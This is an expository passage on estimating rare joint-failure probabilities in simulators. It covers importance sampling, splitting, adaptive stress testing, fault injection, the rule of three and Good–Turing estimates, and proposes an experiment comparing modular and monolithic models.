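Suppose the pump simulator includes the heatwave. An engineer simulates 10,000 days, but raises the chance of a heatwave from one in 10,000 to one in two. All five pumps then fail on about 156 days. To correct for the raised chance, the engineer weights each of these days by 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimated chance that all five pumps fail on a given day is therefore 156 × 0.0002/10,000, or about 3.1 in a million. This matches the true chance, and estimates made this way have a typical error of about 8 percent. Plain simulation would need about 50 million days to be as accurate.

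The ideal q is the original distribution restricted to runs that end in failure, but constructing it would require knowing the answer. The cross-entropy method approximates it by keeping the runs that came closest to failure, fitting a new q to them and repeating. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) applied this method to a driving system with about 500 random inputs and a dangerous event with a probability near one in 100,000. The method gave more precise estimates than the same number of ordinary runs. But if q can't produce some kind of failure, the estimate omits it, and the output doesn't show that anything is missing.

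Splitting is an alternative for failures that develop in stages. Suppose a reservoir floods when the water reaches the sixth of six marks, and one in ten runs at each stage reaches the next mark. The probability of a flood is then 0.1⁶, or one in a million. An engineer can start 1,000 runs at the bottom, then 1,000 from the states in which the water reached the first mark, and so on for each stage. Multiplying the fractions of runs that reached the next mark gives an estimate of the flood probability from 6,000 short runs, whereas a million ordinary runs would produce one flood on average.

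Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) writes the problem as

maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E

where s₀ to sₜ are the states along a path, a₀ to aₜ are the disturbances that the search chooses, and E is the set of failure states. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used reinforcement learning to solve this for ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. They searched for near-collisions between two or three aircraft and reported the results to the developers. Their method doesn't need access to the simulator's internal workings, but like other searches of this kind it can't prove that no failures exist.

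### Why a better search doesn't find a missing link

None of these searches can find a coupling that the simulator lacks. Suppose the engineer applies importance sampling to the model of five independent pumps, raising each pump's failure probability to one half. In 10,000 runs, all five pumps fail about 312 times. From these runs, the engineer estimates the probability that all five fail as 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a typical sampling error below 6 percent, but this estimate is 2.4 billion times too low.

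The same limit applies to learned simulators. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) used an efficient sampler to estimate how often a climate emulator produces extreme heat and drought together in north-west North America. The sampler recovered the joint probability and the strength of the dependence, judged against about ten million ordinary samples from the emulator. This is good evidence that the sampler works, but it doesn't show that the emulator has the right dependence between heat and drought.

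*Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator* (2026) acknowledges this limit. Its emulator was trained on weather data too coarse to represent the strongest hurricanes properly, so the researchers counted storms that reached 975 hPa rather than the lower pressures of major hurricanes.

A safer approach uses the fast model only to choose which cases to examine, and a more accurate model to calculate the answer. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) did this for heatwaves, using an AI emulator's forecasts to choose which runs of the climate simulator to continue. This made the calculation up to about 100 times faster. In *Integration of local and global surrogates for failure probability estimation* (2026), a fast approximation was off by about 3 percent when the true failure probability was 1 percent. For a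 rarer failure, it was off by 49.5 percent, and adding a second approximation focused on the region near failure reduced the error to 0.9 percent.

Lee and colleagues also developed a version of adaptive stress testing that searches for scenarios in which one system fails and another doesn't. An engineer could adapt this to look for joint failures that occur in a detailed simulator but not in the modular one. That could reveal a missing coupling, as long as the detailed simulator includes it.

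### Disturbing the real system

Some couplings will be missing from every available simulator, and the engineer can find those only by testing the real components together. One way to do this is fault injection, which means deliberately causing a fault in one component and watching the others. Netflix has long done this with Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off the company's own servers at random.

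In the earlier example, two server rooms have cooling units that share an electrical circuit, which nobody included in the model. Suppose engineers use heaters to hold room A at 9 degrees above target, on a day with no outside heat, while room B starts at its target. The model predicts that room B will be 2.7 degrees above target after an hour, but the room reaches 7.7. The engineers have found a coupling without knowing that the circuit existed. They should then stop the test, because room B would pass its 10-degree limit in the second hour.

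This test would have found nothing if the engineers had heated room A by only 7 degrees, because the coupling starts above 8. Fault injection therefore trades safety against the chance of finding a coupling. Engineers can reduce the danger by using spare equipment, a small part of the system or a quiet period, but each of these may remove the conditions that activate the coupling.

Injecting a fault into one component can't reveal a common cause such as hot weather, so the engineer would have to heat the whole pump room. To run that test, someone must think of heat as a possible stress, but not of every way it could cause damage.

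When people control the components, testers can run a joint exercise like the Bank of England's instead of causing physical faults. For example, a robotaxi company could send its real remote staff the requests that a simulated fleet would make during a city-wide power cut. That would measure how quickly the staff answer, which the simulator's designers would otherwise have to assume.

### Bounding what nobody has seen

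Suppose an engineer runs all these tests and finds no joint failure. If a failure has probability p in each run, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about 3/n. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons whose patients had not yet suffered a particular complication. They advise using it for more than 30 cases.

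Three million runs without the event show, with 95 percent confidence, that its probability per run is below one in a million. Ten years of daily records without it show only that its probability per day is below about one in 1,200. If the event occurs once in n runs or days, the limit rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

The rule assumes that the runs are independent, unlike those of AI agents that can exchange messages, and that they represent the conditions of actual use. Simulated runs give an upper limit on the failure probability in the simulator only. Multiplying the limits for two components doesn't give a limit on the probability that both fail unless they fail independently. Adding limits is valid, but *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining probabilities makes the estimate increasingly pessimistic. If none of 100 types of failure occurs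 in a million runs, adding their separate limits gives 300 in a million, while treating "any failure" as a single event gives 3 in a million.

The rule of three requires the engineer to name the event first. The Good–Turing method instead estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a type that nobody has seen before:

U = f₁/n

Here n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. Suppose a grid operator classifies 10,000 disturbances by the set of components they affected, and 20 of those sets have occurred only once. The chance that the next disturbance affects a set not seen before is then about 20/10,000, or 0.2 percent.

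*STADS* (2018) applies this method from ecology to software testing, treating each type of program behaviour as a species. It cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n after n tests. For 10,000 disturbances, this guarantees a typical error below one percentage point. That is a weak guarantee when the estimate is 0.2 percent, though the method often does much better in practice. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no test has exposed a bug, the estimate is also an upper limit on the chance that the next test will, because the first bug would be a new type of behaviour. Most new behaviours are harmless, so the actual chance may be much lower.

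Good–Turing also assumes that observations are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change. Otter researchers could not have used it to predict that killer whales were about to change their diet. The estimate can be misleading when records are short. In over 40 percent of ten-year logs from the five pumps, no failure pattern would appear exactly once, so the estimated chance of a new pattern would be zero. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful a new pattern would be.

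### Benchmarks that already do part of the job

The second task is to measure whether modular models as a class understate joint failures, which requires a setting where the truth is known. Several recent studies have built part of such a setting.

The closest study to this problem is *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026). Language models wrote the rules of a board game as code, and a planning program used that code to choose its moves. One rule, which broke ties by counting pieces, decided 2.5 percent of random games but about half of the games between competent players. Code without that rule passed the acceptance test with 100 percent accuracy on random games, and was at least 98 percent accurate on the states that the planner visited. But the planner using it won only 40 percent of its games, counting draws as half, compared with about 50 percent for an even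 match.

A test of 40 random games would miss this rule 36 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for a test of 200. Choosing better test games can help far more than adding random ones. In another game, a faulty model made no errors in 2,000 random games, but replacing one of them with a game by a competent player exposed the fault.

In a sequel, *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), Aguilar Martín varied the rarity directly. A simulated cart could hit a wall, and moving the wall changed the share of random runs that hit it from 32 percent to 0.24 percent. When the model omitted the wall, the planner drove the cart into it in every episode. Examples were sometimes enough to repair the model. OpenAI's GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the data included contact with a wall or a similar stop, but none of 156 attempts succeeded when the obstacle was a two-dimensional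 region. These studies vary rarity well, but they measure a planner's performance rather than the error in a joint failure probability.

Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, trained a factored model and three less structured ones on the same data from artificial systems with 10 or 20 variables. Each model predicted the effects of actions three steps ahead. The factored model had the lowest error in all 396 paired comparisons, and a planner that used it chose fewer unsafe actions on average. The factored model's advantage was greatest for the larger systems and for combinations of actions absent from the training data. This is good evidence for modular models, but every link in these systems is always present, and the systems' equations have the same form as the factored model's.

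Madapathi withdrew a claim, made in an earlier version of the study, of a 36-fold improvement in safety. The model had learned a graph with no links, and its apparent advantage came from a task that didn't require any. Anyone who compares modular models should therefore inspect the graphs they learned as well as their scores.

*CausalDynamics*, by Herdeanu, Buch and colleagues (2025), could supply the artificial systems. It contains more than 5,300 graphs of coupled equations, with options for hidden common causes, time delays and noise. Its standard links pass on a fixed multiple of the input, so a researcher would have to add a condition that switches them on.

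Other benchmarks show why failure prediction should be scored separately. *ScratchWorld* (2026) asked seven AI models whether one program step would trigger an event. Together, the models caught only 10 of the 420 real events and raised two false alarms. These were not modular simulators, so the result is another warning against assuming that monolithic models handle rare interactions well. *WorldFailBench* (2026) found that simulators can match a robot's overall success rate while getting the types and timing of its failures wrong. They also often understated how much changing the scene affects success. The benchmark didn't isolate the effect of the simulators' structure.

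### A proposed experiment

None of these studies compares true and predicted joint failure probabilities for modular and monolithic models trained on the same data. The experiment proposed here would make that comparison.

The researcher first writes a simulator with 20 components. Each has a load that drifts at random, and its failure probability rises with the load. A few weak links are always active. The researcher then plants one extra coupling and varies three of its properties:

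| Property | Values |
|---|---|
| Share of steps on which it is active | One in 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 or a million |
| Strength while active | Weak, medium or strong |
| Sign | Makes joint failure more likely or less likely |

This gives 30 conditions. In each condition, half of the systems should use a direct link and the other half a common cause. Every training log has 100,000 steps, so it contains about 1,000 examples of the most frequent couplings. Only about one log in ten contains any example of the rarest.

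The protective couplings need careful design, because a rare coupling can raise the probability of a joint failure far more than it can lower it. If joint failures are spread evenly over all steps, a protective coupling that is active on one step in 10,000 can prevent at most one joint failure in 10,000. It matters only if it acts in a state where joint failures would otherwise be common. For example, if a safety device ensures that exactly one of two pumps fails in a heatwave, a model that includes the heatwave but not the device would overstate the pumps' joint failure probability by a factor of about 26.

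The researcher trains four models on each log:

- a modular model with one fixed graph, learned from the log
- a modular model whose graph changes with the state
- a monolithic model
- a modular model with the true graph, including the planted coupling, to show how well a model can do when it only has to learn the strengths.

All four should get the same amount of computation and tuning. A trivial forecast that multiplies the components' average failure rates would also help. In *Modeling What Changes*, the box-pushing study, predictions 20 steps ahead were at least 3.4 times as accurate as the monolithic model's, but still worse than assuming that no box would move.

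The main outcome is

R = predicted joint failure probability / true joint failure probability

The researcher can calculate R by giving each model the same set of true states, averaging its predicted probability that both components fail at the next step, and dividing by the true average from the simulator's equations. An R of 0.01 means that the model's average is 100 times too low. For cascades over many steps, splitting can estimate both the model's probability and the true one. Given Aguilar Martín's result, some of the test states should come from a planner that uses the model, since the planner may visit states that are rare in the log.

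### How many systems, and how to read the result

An R below 1 in most systems would not by itself show that a method is biased. Suppose a method estimates the probability of joint failure by counting joint failures in a log, and logs contain 0.1 of them on average. About 90 percent of logs contain none, so the estimate from those logs is zero, which is too low. In the other 10 percent, the estimate is at least ten times too high. The estimates average to the true probability, even though about nine in ten are too low.

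The researcher should therefore report the average R and also compare R between the two types of model when they are trained on the same log. If neither type tends to give a lower R, the modular model's R will be lower in about half of the systems. Detecting an increase to 65 percent, with an 80 percent chance of success and a 5 percent false-alarm rate, takes about 90 systems per condition.

Estimating the average of R takes more logs for the rarest couplings. Collecting 100 examples, which gives a typical error of around 10 percent, would take about 1,000 logs. With 1,000 systems in each of the six rarest conditions and 90 in each of the other 24, the experiment needs 8,160 systems and about 33,000 trained models. If each model takes a minute to train, one processor could train them all in 23 days.

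The researcher should decide in advance how large an error counts, perhaps a factor of two, and publish how each result would bear on the claim:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Fixed-graph models are too low even with dozens of examples in the log, and monolithic models are not | Fixed modular structure causes understatement |
| Fixed-graph models are too low, but those with changing graphs are accurate | The fixed graph is at fault, and modular models can avoid the problem |
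| All types are too low by similar factors | The shortage of examples is at fault, whatever the structure |
| Fixed-graph models are too low for harmful couplings and too high for protective ones | The error is towards independence, so its direction in practice depends on which couplings are more common |
| Fixed-graph models are at least as accurate as monolithic ones at every rarity | The claim of systematic understatement is wrong for this kind of system |

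Kim expects structured states to be easier to reason about, but proposes a similar standard. By that standard, the case for structure is overstated if monolithic models do equally well on unfamiliar interventions with the same amount of computation.

*AnyGoal* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that a factored model can handle new combinations of conditions if its training data cover each local mechanism. The proof doesn't cover new kinds of interaction. The researcher should therefore plant some couplings that follow the same equations as the ordinary links and some that don't. Modular models will probably do well on the first kind and badly on the second.

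### A backtest on real records

The experiment can show how models respond to rare couplings, but the researcher chooses how common those couplings are. A backtest on real records would show whether the errors matter in practice. This is also a proposal, and power grids are a good place to start because utilities publish long outage records, such as the fourteen years of data from the Bonneville Power Administration:

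1. Choose the utilities by a fixed rule, such as all those with at least ten years of public data. Selecting grids because they suffered a blackout would bias the result.
2. Define the joint failures in advance, for example two or more lines failing in the same hour, or cascades of at least ten outages.
3. Fit a modular and a monolithic model to the first part of each record, using nothing that people learned later.
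4. Compare the number of joint failures that each model predicts for the remaining years with the number that occurred.

The comparison needs a reasonable number of events. If a model predicts one joint failure and two occur, that is weak evidence of a missing coupling, because chance alone would produce two or more 26 percent of the time. If it predicts ten, chance would produce 20 or more only 0.35 percent of the time. Pooling twenty utilities with half a predicted event each would bring the prediction to ten, although a storm that hits several of them should count as one event.

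The researcher would also have to allow for new lines, retired power stations and changes in what utilities record. Where raw measurements exist, they are better than classified incidents, since the oscillations before the Iberian blackout met none of the official criteria for an incident. A similar test could use records of stalled robotaxis, but a few years of data from a handful of cities would contain very few city-wide failures.

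Even a large backtest can check only fairly frequent joint failures. Four years of test data from 20 utilities amount to 80 utility-years. If no large blackout occurred in that time, the rule of three would show only that such blackouts happen less often than about once every 27 years per utility.
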